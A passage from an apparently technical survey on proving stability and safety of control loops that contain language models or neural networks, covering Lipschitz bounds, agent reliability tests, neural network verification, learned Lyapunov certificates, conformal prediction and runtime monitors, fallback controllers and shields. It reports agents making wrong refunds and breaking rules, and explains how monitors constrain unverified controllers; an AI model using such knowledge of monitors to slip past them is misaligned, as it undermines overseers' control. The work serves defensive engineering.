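The stability argument limits the effect of wrong answers from the model. Let δ be the size of the difference between the model's settings and the ideal ones. If the fast controller's command changes by at most L times any change in its settings, an error of δ changes the command by at most Lδ. If the fast loop is also input-to-state stable, so that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations, the machine ends up within a limited distance of where it should be, and that distance depends on δ and the time between calls to the model. In the parking example, a target that is 0.3 metres too far from the wall leaves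 the robot 0.3 metres too far away.

Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem". For each system, designers have to establish the relevant facts about the fast controller, the timing of the calls and the probability of large errors. Du and Chan later acknowledge that nobody can yet establish that probability in general. A language model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, so its error rate can't be read off the probabilities it assigns.

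Even a known error probability would not bound the model's errors. If the model is called once a minute and each call has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an intolerable error, the chance of at least one such error in a day is about 76 per cent.

A simple range check can bound the error in a language model's output. If the software accepts only parking distances from 0.5 to 3 metres, the error can never exceed 2.5 metres, whatever the model writes. This bound comes from the range check and does not measure how good the model is, so the robot may still park 2.5 metres from the intended position. The designer also has to prove that the fast loop is stable for every permitted setting and for the changes between them.

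The systems in the survey have weaker guarantees the more directly the model controls the machine. LLM4PLC uses a model to write code for industrial controllers, which engineers can verify before they install it. In SayCan, the model chooses among a robot's skills, and a separate learned component screens out infeasible ones. RT-2 outputs robot actions directly and has essentially no formal guarantee. Du and Chan found almost no stability analyses of complete control loops that include a language model, and no benchmark for whether such loops stay stable when the model makes errors.

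### How sensitive is a language model?

Eslami and Yu also leave the language model's contribution open. They say their sensitivity constants may be hard to determine for decision processes that involve language models, and they set the term for misunderstood messages to zero.

A Lipschitz bound would be one way to limit a model's errors. It is a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Language models lack such a bound in general. In their attention layers, the input determines how strongly each part of the text affects the others, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that this leaves no limit on how much the output can change. A bound exists if the size of the inputs is limited, but *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) reports that the bound for a single attention layer grows with the square root of the text's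 length. A conversation 100 times as long therefore has a bound 10 times as large.

Researchers have also tried to enforce a bound during training. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 correctly predicted 21 per cent of the tokens in internet text, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The model's true sensitivity may be far lower, but a bound that large rules out nothing in practice. The model was also much smaller than those that run today's agents.

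Even a small bound on how much the network's output can change with its input would not guarantee that the agent's action is stable. The network calculates scores for possible next words, and other software picks one. If "approve" and "refuse" have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the input can reverse the decision.

Other researchers measure how much an agent's behaviour varies. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on a general assistant benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks, some of which involve refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times, with random sampling switched off where the model allowed it. Rounding differences and server load can still change the output.

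The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, which matters if a rule requires a check before a payment.

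Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each task in five ways and, in separate runs, made tools fail at random with a probability of 20 per cent. Most agents coped well with the tool failures, but many were sensitive to the wording. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations, although the newest models broke fewer rules overall. (Another language model judged the violations, so the counts may contain errors.)

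These results can help a shop choose between models, but they are averages over selected tasks. A stability proof needs a limit on the worst disturbance, and an average can hide that disturbance. Suppose one agent overpays by $5 in 1 case in 100 and another overpays by $5,000 in 1 case in 100,000. Both lose an average of 5 cents per case. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the second pattern as common among agents, with mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. A test of 1,000 cases would probably miss the $5,000 error.

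### State, distance and settling for a refund

A robot's position and speed are natural choices for its state, and its distance from the target can be measured in metres, but a refund agent has no such obvious quantities. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) defines the agent's state as everything in the model's context plus any lasting memory. A proof about the closed loop would also have to include the order record, the payment system and the customer, whose behaviour follows no known equation.

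*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys a different approach, which treats the model's internal numbers as the state and analyses their stability. This may help engineers understand the model, but an agent can pay every fraudulent claim it receives while those numbers stay within narrow limits.

Distance between actions is also hard to define. A refund of $60 is $10 away from a refund of $50, but there is no natural distance between approving a claim and refusing it. For a coding agent, renaming a variable can change thousands of characters without affecting what the program does, while one wrong character in a command can delete a database.

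In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) measured how close texts are in meaning. He converted each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculated a similarity score that he had calibrated against human judgements. He then gave an 8-billion-parameter model a sentence about music and fed its answers back to it, one after another, 50 times.

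Under a prompt to make a sentence more fluent while keeping exactly the same meaning, the similarity between successive versions was 0.82 to 0.95, and the texts stayed in one region of meaning after about 20 steps. Under a prompt to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea, similarity mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, and the texts never settled.

The experiment used one model and one starting sentence, without tools or an environment. The number of stable regions in the rewriting loop also depended on the chosen threshold, ranging from five at the strictest setting to one at the loosest. Tacheny makes no claims about behavior after step 50 and argues that the classical stability theorems don't carry over because nobody can verify their conditions for a model that transforms text. The rewriting loop also settled at a similarity of about 0.75 to the original sentence, although the prompt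 had told the model to preserve the meaning exactly, which shows that a loop can settle on a wrong answer.

*Drift No More?* (2025) studies how far a model's replies diverge from those of a reference model during a conversation. In the experiments, the divergence fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing with every turn. The paper describes this with a simple equation for the divergence D at turn t:

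D(t + 1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − correction

Here g is the model's systematic tendency to drift or recover, and the correction comes from interventions such as reminders. If g(D) = 0.1 − 0.2D, for example, D settles at 0.5 without noise or reminders. If the noise never exceeds 0.05 in size, D eventually stays within about 0.25 of that level. A reminder that subtracts 0.04 every turn lowers the level to 0.3. Du and Chan need this kind of result, but the equation assumes that the noise is bounded, which is the point in doubt.

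Progress towards a goal is another possible measure. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* calls an agent stable if its expected progress never decreases. By this definition, an agent that does nothing is stable, while a coding agent that temporarily breaks ten tests during a sensible redesign may not be. The paper's measure of control lag, the number of steps between detecting a problem and a correction reaching the model, is easier to apply. If a refund agent makes one payment per step, a lag of three steps can mean three more wrong payments.

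A deeper problem with the analogy to physical control systems is that agents can do irreversible harm. A robot pushed off course by a gust can drive back, but a shop may never recover a wrong refund, and a coding agent can't restore the only copy of a file it has deleted. An agent could do serious damage, then behave steadily for the rest of the run and still count as having settled. For this kind of harm, an invariant is more useful than a stability proof. For example, the rule that refunds on an order never exceed its price requires no distance, decay rate or bound on the model's error.

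## Verifying controllers that are neural networks

A fixed rule checks every refund that the shop's language model proposes. When a neural network sets a robot's speed directly, no such rule checks its output, so a proof has to cover the network itself.

The queries for gaps and contradictions don't help here, because a network computes exactly one output for every input. It therefore always has coverage and consistency, even if its outputs are useless. Many networks do contain something like guards, because they consist largely of ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each combination of active and inactive ReLUs acts as one linear rule, which applies in one region of the input space. But training determines the borders of these regions, nobody can say what the regions mean, and there can be billions of them.

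Designers can still ask whether every input in one set produces an output in another. Suppose the shop's fraud score comes from a small network that reads the refund amount, the account age and a few other numbers. The shop might require a score of at least 0.7 whenever the account is less than two days old and the refund is above $400. A verifier tries to prove that all such requests meet this requirement or to find one that doesn't. This approach rarely works for the language model, because nobody knows how to describe "every message from a dishonest customer" as a set of numbers.

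### Bounds and splits

Consider a network with two ReLUs and one input x between 0 and 1:

u = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x)

Suppose u is a speed command that must never exceed 0.2. The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. The upper bound of 1 is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it combines the first ReLU's value at x = 1 with the second's value at x = 0.

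Splitting the input at x = 0.5, where the first ReLU becomes active, gives a better answer. Below 0.5, u equals −x, and above it, u equals x − 1. Each piece is linear, so its extreme values lie at its ends. The true range is therefore −0.5 to 0, which meets the requirement. If the designer had also required u to stay above −0.4, x = 0.5 would be a counterexample.

Bound propagation can also use straight lines as bounds, which preserves the dependence on x. If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least αz, for any α between 0 and 1. With z = 2x − 1, the upper line is x, so u = ReLU(z) − x is at most x − x = 0. With α = 0, the lower bound on u is −x, which can be as low as −1. With α = 0.5, it is (x − 0.5) − x = −0.5, so a good choice of α gives the exact range of u, −0.5 to 0, without a split.

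Larger networks usually need both bounding and splitting, which branch-and-bound combines. It first bounds the output over the whole input set. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the input set, or treats a ReLU as active in one branch and inactive in the other, and bounds each part again. It stops when it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample. Each undecided ReLU can double the number of parts, so 30 of them can produce about a billion. Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits, because a ReLU needs no split if the bounds show that its input is always positive or always negative. But the problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm is fast in every case.

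An annual competition tests verification tools on such questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which ended in July 2026 and ranked 13 tools. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earn 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, optimizes slopes such as α above and includes the decisions made at each split when it computes later bounds.

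The competition's networks range from small ones for aircraft collision avoidance to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Verifiers can attempt networks this large because a typical image task is to check whether slight changes to the pixels of a single picture can change its label. A controller has to behave well throughout its operating domain, so the size of these classifiers is a poor guide to which controllers a tool can verify.

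### Following the loop over time

Unlike a bound on one command, reachability analysis shows where the robot could end up. It calculates a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach. The analysis begins with a set of starting states, bounds the network's command over that set, uses a model of the environment to bound the next states, and repeats from there. If none of the sets touches the wall, no run from those starting states hits the wall during the period covered.

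The error in these sets can grow at every step. If the parking robot, whose error halves every second, starts within 0.2 metres of its target, its error after one second is at most 0.1 metres, because the correction always opposes the error. A naive calculation bounds the error (at most 0.2 metres either way) and the correction (at most 0.1 metres either way) separately, which gives a bound of 0.3 metres. After ten seconds the naive bound has grown to 11.5 metres, while the true error is at most 0.2 millimetres. The shape of the set also matters. The smallest upright box that contains a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area, so a loop that rotates the state can inflate the set repeatedly.

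Better tools describe each state and command as a function of the starting state, plus a small error interval, so related quantities can cancel. Some use zonotopes, shapes with parallel sides that can turn with the motion. If the error still grows too large, the tool can split the starting set and follow each part separately.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools worked on 12 closed-loop verification tasks. The controllers are far smaller than the image classifiers. One, for cruise control, has five layers of 20 neurons and must keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front slows down. Another, with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, must steer a simple model of a car into a small target area within 10 seconds. The car starts in a box that is 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in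 heading and in speed. Covering a range of 1 in each of these four variables would take 4 million boxes of that size.

A result for 5 seconds does not cover the sixth second unless the reachable set has shrunk back inside the starting set. In that case, the same argument applies again from there, so the guarantee has no time limit.

The model also has to match how the controller runs. One of the four tools, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously, but the cruise controller acts only every 0.1 seconds. A proof from immrax therefore applies to a different control loop from the one in the task.

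### Training a controller together with its proof

A Lyapunov function, whose steady decrease proves that a loop settles, gives a guarantee without a time limit. Neural Lyapunov control trains two networks at once, the controller and a candidate function V. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Train both networks on sampled states, with a penalty wherever V fails to decrease.
2. Search quickly for a counterexample, a state in the region where V does not decrease.
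3. If the search finds one, add it to the training data and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise run a verifier on the whole region. If the proof fails, train again.

The loop dx/dt = −kx + x³ illustrates this when training can change only k. With V = x²/2, V decreases wherever x² is below k. Suppose k starts at 1 and the designer wants a proof for every x between −1.5 and 1.5. The search returns the counterexample x = 1.2, and training raises k to 1.5. V now decreases at 1.2, but the next search returns 1.4. Once k exceeds 2.25, no counterexample remains. A real controller has hundreds or thousands of weights, so a change that makes V decrease at one state can stop it decreasing at another, and the procedure may never finish.

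Training from random weights often fails, so some methods start from a standard linear controller that works near the target. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) and *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) both use this approach.

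Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, instead estimate the region of attraction in a first stage. They train V to resemble a Zubov function, which is 0 at the target, stays below 1 inside the region of attraction and reaches 1 at its edge. For dx/dt = −x + x³, whose region runs from −1 to 1, x² is such a function. The current V therefore roughly maps the region, so the software can pick training states on both sides of the edge. Random sampling would seldom land inside the region. In one task, balancing a pole on a cart, the final region filled less than 1 per cent of the training domain. The search for counterexamples starts only in the second stage.

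The experiments show that a verifier is necessary even when every simulated run settles. For the cart-pole, all sampled runs settled after the first stage alone, but formal verification failed every time until the second stage was added, after which it always succeeded. Li and colleagues also simulated more than a million runs of a drone with 12 state variables. All of them settled, yet longer searches often still found states where V did not decrease. Such a state means that there is no proof, though the fault may lie in V rather than the controller.

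### Recent results

The table gives average regions and typical times. The regions come in different units, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

| Method | System | State variables | Certified region | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training | Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | Volume 2,946 (best earlier method: 488) | 4 seconds |
| | Cart-pole | 4 | Volume 306 (best earlier method: 0.93) | 21 hours |
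| | Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof only that runs never leave one set | 58 hours |
| Lipschitz networks | Pendulum | 2 | 72% of the state space considered | 1 second |
| | Cart-pole | 4 | 5.4% of the state space considered | 14 seconds |
| | Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | A region around hovering | 8 minutes |
| | Robot arm | 8 | A region around its resting position | 9.5 hours |
| Structured functions | Pendulum | 2 | Area 132, extended to 821 | 4 minutes, including training |
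| | Path tracking | 2 | Area 14, extended to 24 | 3 minutes, including training |

Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to handle the derivatives in the Lyapunov condition. The extended version took 3 to 4 seconds on the systems with two state variables, while dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic, took from 2 minutes to 11 hours.

Wei and colleagues use Lipschitz networks, whose output can change only at a limited rate. This also limits how sharply V can curve, so the verifier can check larger boxes. In their worst-case formulas for eight state variables, making the tolerance ten times finer multiplies the number of boxes by 100 million with the simplest bounds, but by 10,000 with bounds that use the function's slope.

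The 14-second proof for their cart-pole covers a much smaller region than the 21-hour proof by Li and colleagues. Its region has a volume of roughly 0.5 (5.4 per cent of a state space of about 8.9), against 306 for Li and colleagues. The two cart-poles also differ in their parameters, and only the faster proof allows for friction. The tools can be fragile as well. In tests by Wei and colleagues, α,β-CROWN completed the check that V decreases for the pendulum but failed with errors on the other five systems.

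Ledesma Martin and Pauli choose network structures that make V zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so the verifier only has to check that V decreases. The verifier encodes the networks as constraints, with one yes/no variable for each undecided ReLU. After a successful proof, it tries to extend the region ring by ring without further training. Their best network structure beat a plain quadratic V on the pendulum, with an extended area of 821 against 324. But a neural V isn't always worth the effort. On path tracking, the quadratic V reached 56 against 24 and took half the time.

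Most of these proofs leave out a small area around the target, where V decreases too slowly to check reliably. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* that this gap can let a verifier accept a controller that fails to stabilize the system. Li and colleagues reduce the risk by proving that runs enter a small set and never leave it. This shows that the system ends up near its target, but not that it settles exactly there.

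### A known model, few variables, exact measurements

All of these proofs start from equations for the environment. If the equations are slightly wrong, the designer can treat the difference as a disturbance in a robust proof, as Wei and colleagues recommend. But the disturbances in their examples are tiny. The wind on the two-kilogram drone exerts a force equal to the weight of 0.6 grams, and the extra load on the robot arm is about 2.5 grams. The designer also needs a reliable limit on the model's error, and finding one is a separate problem.

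If a network has learned the model from data, Lu and colleagues require V to decrease by a margin of at least

M(ε + K₁δ + K₂δ)

Here M is the steepness of V, ε is the error of the learned model, and δ is the spacing between samples. K₁ and K₂ limit how quickly the true and learned dynamics, respectively, can change from one state to another. The designer can calculate K₂ from the learned model, but K₁ depends on the real environment, which the designer doesn't know.

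The next obstacle is the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten slices produces 100 boxes for two variables, 100 million for eight and a trillion for twelve. Verifiers avoid most of these boxes, but Wei and colleagues still call scalability a fundamental challenge. The largest system in the table is the 8-variable arm, and its controller has only 32 hidden neurons.

The controllers in the table also receive the exact state, such as a position and a speed. Real sensors have errors, and a controller can amplify them. Wei and colleagues allow the cart-pole controller to change its force by up to 84 newtons per unit of change in the state. A measurement error of 0.01 could therefore change the force by up to 0.84 newtons, about 40 times the friction that the proof allows for. They suggest filtering the measurements, but the proof would then have to include the filter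 as part of the control loop.

Verification is much harder when the controller takes camera images as input. A color image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, and no equation defines which images a robot can see from a given place. A verifier can check slight changes to one photograph of a wet floor, but it can't check all such photographs because it has no description of that set.

### Rounding

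Verification methods usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore compute different commands from the same network.

This led to conflicting results in the competition, where one tool could prove a property and another could return a counterexample that was valid only within a tolerance. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it violates the property without any tolerance when a fixed reference program runs the network. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that returned the counterexample still gets its points, but the other tool's proof stands. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge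 that cases very close to the border may still depend on numerical details.

Designers can guard against rounding errors by proving a stricter property than they need, with a margin larger than any such error. But the margins in learned certificates can be very thin. For the drone and the robot arm, Wei and colleagues require V to decrease at a rate of one millionth of the state's distance from the target. Their algorithm may also report success if the condition holds to within one millionth. At distances below 1, the required decrease is smaller than that tolerance, so such a success would not strictly prove that V decreases.

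### After a weight update

A certificate for a frozen controller covers one exact set of weights. In the small network above, u never exceeds 0. If further training changes the first weight from 2 to 2.1, u reaches 0.1 at x = 1, so a 5 per cent change in one weight makes the certificate false. The original requirement, that u never exceeds 0.2, still holds, but the old proof doesn't show this, so somebody has to verify the new network.

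The designer can sometimes cover future updates in advance by treating the weight as another unknown. For every first weight between 1.9 and 2.1, u is at most 0.1, so one proof of the 0.2 limit covers all of these networks, as long as the software rejects any update outside that range. This is harder for a network with a thousand weights, because treating them all as unknowns makes the bounds loose. Proofs for adaptive controllers cover updates differently, by including the adaptation law, but the certificates in the table contain no such law.

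Another option is to compare the old and new networks. If a proof for the old network holds under any disturbance to its commands up to a certain size, it also holds for the new one, provided the two networks' commands never differ by more than that. Checking this condition is again a question about sets, this time with two networks, and the property language introduced for the 2026 competition can express it.

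Otherwise the verifier has to run again. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's training procedure already does this at the end of each round. On the pendulum, their best structure needed one round every time, while an ordinary network needed more than five on average. Repeating the proof is quick for the pendulum but takes 9.5 hours for the robot arm. If the arm's controller updated itself every hour, it would never operate with a valid certificate. It is safer to keep the last certified version in service until a new version passes.

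### Guarantees that hold on average

If no proof is feasible, designers can wrap the network in a monitor or settle for a statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction provides such a guarantee without analysing the network's internals, so it works for large networks and camera images. Suppose the robot estimates its distance to the wall from a camera. The designer takes 99 new images at measured distances, calculates the error of each estimate and sorts the errors. If the 90th smallest is 0.12 metres, the error on the next image is at most 0.12 metres with at least 90 per cent probability.

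This works because the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, if all the images come from the same source in no particular order. For n images and a permitted failure rate of a, the designer uses the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up. A guarantee of 99.9 per cent therefore needs at least 999 images. With 99, the designer would need the 100th smallest error, which doesn't exist.

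The guarantee is an average over situations. If nine images in ten show daylight, the bound may hold for all of them and fail for every image taken at night. The guarantee also applies to single images rather than whole drives. A robot that takes ten images a second takes 100 during a ten-second drive, and the error may exceed the bound on about ten of them. To get a guarantee for whole drives, the designer can record 99 drives and find the largest error in each. The 90th smallest of these 99 errors is then a bound that holds for every image of the next drive with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

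When the data distribution shifts, for instance because the robot moves to a building with glass walls, the guarantee no longer applies as stated. If the shift changes the probability of any event by at most 15 percentage points, the 90 per cent guarantee falls to 75 per cent at worst. But the designer needs data from the new building to estimate the size of the shift, and might as well use them to recalibrate.

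Some versions widen the bound after each miss and narrow it slightly after each success. They can keep the long-run share of misses near a target even when the data change, provided the software later receives the true distance. Like the shop's fraud threshold, such a method can meet its target on average and still fail when it matters. For example, weeks of overly wide bounds in empty corridors can offset a series of misses in front of a glass wall.

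A controller can also cause the shift itself. Suppose the designer records the 99 drives while the robot moves cautiously, then relies on the resulting bound of 0.12 metres to let it drive faster and brake later. The robot now photographs walls at higher speed and from closer up, so the images blur and the errors grow. The bound was calibrated on drives with the old controller, so the designer has to record new drives with the new one, and repeat this if the new bound changes the controller's behaviour again. Retraining the network also requires a new calibration, though 99 drives may take much less work than a new proof.

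Even recalibration is difficult in the shop, because staff find out whether a refund request was fraudulent mainly by reviewing it, and they review only requests that score above the threshold. The shop therefore has few reliable measurements of error for low-scoring requests, which will include a successful fraudster's.

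## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

Every retrained network needs a new proof, and nobody can write such a proof for a large language model. Designers can avoid both problems with runtime assurance, in which they verify a monitor that detects approaching danger, a simple fallback controller that can deal with it, and the switch between the fallback and the complex controller. The complex controller itself stays unverified.

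If these parts work, the agent stays safe whatever the complex controller does. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety proof therefore gets no harder as the complex controller grows, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller. An agent may be safe if its monitor intervenes every few seconds, but it will get little done.

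### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) illustrates runtime monitoring and fallback with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list, but not add, delete or change any items, and then check in a single pass whether the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

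Control software often can't tell whether a command is correct. Simplex therefore checks something weaker, namely whether the system could still recover after carrying the command out. In each cycle:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller calculates its own command.
3. The monitor predicts where the proposed command would lead and checks whether the fallback could still take over from there.
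4. If it could, the switch passes on the proposed command. Otherwise it passes on the fallback's command.

Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight control programs. The normal program is new and complex, while the secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. When the normal program is in control, the aircraft should stay within conditions where the secondary program can keep it stable.

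The computer must also support the scheme. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the fallback or the switch, that the fallback always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have planned for. A braking program that shares an overloaded processor with a large neural network could fail the timing requirement.

### Handing over and handing back

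Suppose the robot now drives towards the wall at 4 metres per second, and its fallback brakes at 2 metres per second every second. It needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. If half a second passes between detection and braking, the robot covers another 2 metres, so the monitor has to act at least 6 metres from the wall.

Even 6 metres is too little if the complex controller can speed the robot up during that half second. If the robot accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, it reaches 4.5 metres per second and needs about 7.2 metres in total to stop. A proof that the monitor acts early enough must therefore assume the worst command the complex controller could give before the fallback takes over.

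The fallback also has to work from every state in which it might receive control. As with the earlier braking invariant, a robot that hasn't hit the wall yet may already be unable to avoid it. Hobbs and colleagues call a state safe only if it breaks no rule now and the controller can avoid breaking one later.

Finally, the designer has to decide when the complex controller gets control back. Let h be the robot's spare distance, the distance to the wall minus what it needs to react and stop:

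h = d − 0.5v − v²/4

At 4 metres per second, h is zero at 6 metres. Full braking raises h by 1 metre every second. If the monitor returned control as soon as h was positive, the complex controller could get it back after a tenth of a second, accelerate and lose it again, so the robot would jerk between accelerating and braking. If the monitor instead waits until h reaches 1 metre, a form of hysteresis, the fallback keeps control for about a second each time.

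### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the whole command, although a small correction is often enough. A safety filter instead sends the permitted command closest to the proposed one. For the robot, h can serve as the barrier function, so the filter requires dh/dt ≥ −αh. The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at the commanded rate a, which gives

dh/dt = −v − (0.5 + v/2)a

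The barrier condition therefore sets an upper limit on a:

a ≤ (αh − v)/(0.5 + v/2)

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 4 metres per second, the filter does the following:

| Distance to wall | Spare distance h | Highest permitted a | A proposal of +1 becomes | A proposal of −1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m | 8 m | +1.6 | +1 | −1 |
| 10 m | 4 m | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 m | 2 m | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1 |
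| 6 m | 0 m | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 |

At 10 metres, the filter stops the robot from accelerating, and after that it makes the robot slow down gradually. Where h is zero, the filter requires a braking rate of 2v/(1 + v), which is below 2 at every speed, so the brakes can always achieve it.

This calculation treats each command as taking effect immediately and keeps the half-second allowance as a margin. If commands arrive half a second late, the filter must use the position and speed the robot will have by then.

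### When no permitted command exists

Suppose the robot carries a tall stack of boxes that topples if it brakes harder than 1 metre per second every second. At 4 metres per second and 6 metres from the wall, the barrier requires a braking rate of at least 1.6, but the boxes topple above 1, so no command satisfies both limits. The wet floor described earlier causes the same failure because the robot cannot brake harder than 1 there. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that one earlier method, which solves an optimisation problem while the system runs, may also find no solution.

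The designer can repair both cases by calculating the barrier with the weaker braking rate from the start:

h = d − 0.5v − v²/2

The robot now needs 10 metres at full speed. When h is zero, the filter requires a braking rate of v/(0.5 + v), which is always below 1, so the boxes don't fall and the brakes can achieve it. But the robot also slows down earlier when it carries nothing and the floor is dry.

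For more complicated machines, engineers may be unable to specify every safe state. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative for systems with a known fallback, such as full braking. The software calculates where the fallback would take the system from its current state and checks that it would end up in a smaller set of states already known to be safe. The designer should also decide in advance which limit to break if no command satisfies them all. For example, a robot carrying boxes should probably drop them rather than hit a person.

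### Shields from temporal specifications

Barrier functions suit limits on distance and speed. For rules about the order or timing of events, a program can construct a shield from a specification in temporal logic. The shield blocks any action that could make a violation unavoidable.

The construction starts with a finite model of the environment, extended to record any facts about the past that the specification refers to. The program marks every state that violates the specification. It then marks each state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. If the starting state is still unmarked, the shield allows exactly the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

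Suppose the shop promises an answer within 24 hours, only staff may decide claims above $100, and staff need up to 4 hours. A large claim still with the agent at hour 21 is marked, because staff might not finish until hour 25. At hour 20, only handing the claim over avoids a marked state, so the shield lets the agent collect information until then and forces the handover. A rule that only looked for a missed deadline would do nothing until hour 24.

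If staff could take 30 hours, the starting state would also be marked, and the designer would learn before deployment that no shield can ensure the promise is kept. The method has the same limits as model checking. If staff are on holiday, for example, the customer still waits even though the shield hands the claim over on time. A shield that only blocks actions also can't enforce a progress property that has no deadline.

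Researchers also use shields during reinforcement learning, so that a controller can learn by trial and error without trying the most dangerous actions.

### A learned Lyapunov filter for a robot arm

A filter can also enforce stability. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) tests one on simulated robot arms. A standard adaptive controller moves the arm, and a network trained by reinforcement learning adds corrections to the motor torques. Another network supplies the Lyapunov function V. The filter changes the torques as little as possible while making V shrink at a rate of at least α.

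For these arms, dV/dt depends linearly on the torques τ, so the requirement has the form b·τ ≤ c, where b and c depend on the arm's current state. The closest permitted torques are

τ − b × max(0, b·τ − c)/|b|²

The software can calculate this without a search. The only case with no solution is when b is zero and c is negative, which means that the torques have no influence on V and V isn't shrinking fast enough by itself. Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that V decays exponentially if this case never occurs, the model is exact and the arm stays within the region considered. A further theorem allows for model errors by adding a safety margin to the constraint.

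These conditions can't all hold indefinitely in the task they tested. Their V measures both the joint angles and the tracking errors. If V went to zero, the angles and errors would too, and so would the reference path, which is the difference between them. But the arm's reference path in the tests keeps swinging back and forth.

The table gives the tracking error of a two-joint arm in radians, averaged over five runs.

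| Load | Normal friction: standard controller | Normal friction: learned filter | Fivefold friction: standard controller | Fivefold friction: learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0.500 | 22.103 | 0.465 | 0.584 |
| 0.2 kg | 0.418 | 3.602 | 0.400 | 0.917 |
| 0.4 kg | 0.416 | 0.194 | 0.405 | 0.209 |
| 0.6 kg | 0.459 | 0.491 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| 1.0 kg | 0.575 | 0.723 | 0.544 | 0.748 |
| 1.5 kg | 0.689 | 0.879 | 0.646 | 0.861 |

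The learned system halved the error at 0.4 kilograms but did worse at most other loads. For 0.2 kilograms with high friction, the paper's text gives 0.272 instead of 0.917, which would be an improvement. Cirrincione and Fagiolini say that tracking never failed in 80 runs with loads of at least 0.4 kilograms, but they did 80 runs in total across all eight loads, and only 60 of those had loads that heavy.

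They attribute the failure without a load partly to the filter. When b is close to zero, dividing by |b|² turns tiny errors into large torques. For example, if |b| is 0.001 and the proposal exceeds the limit by 0.01, the correction has magnitude 10. Switching the filter off when b was near zero reduced the instability but didn't remove it.

A separate comparison at 0.4 kilograms, without the safety margin, found improvements of 41 per cent with normal friction and 24 per cent with high friction. With the margin, the arm tracked 6 and 13 per cent worse than the standard controller. The theorem about model errors therefore does not cover the version that performed best.

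On a simulated seven-joint arm, the learned system came within 1.7 per cent of a standard controller that had an exact model, and the filter intervened about a third of the time. When training resumed from an earlier checkpoint, it intervened about 70 per cent of the time, and changing the training reward made little difference. Cirrincione and Fagiolini therefore advise retraining V from scratch whenever the task changes.

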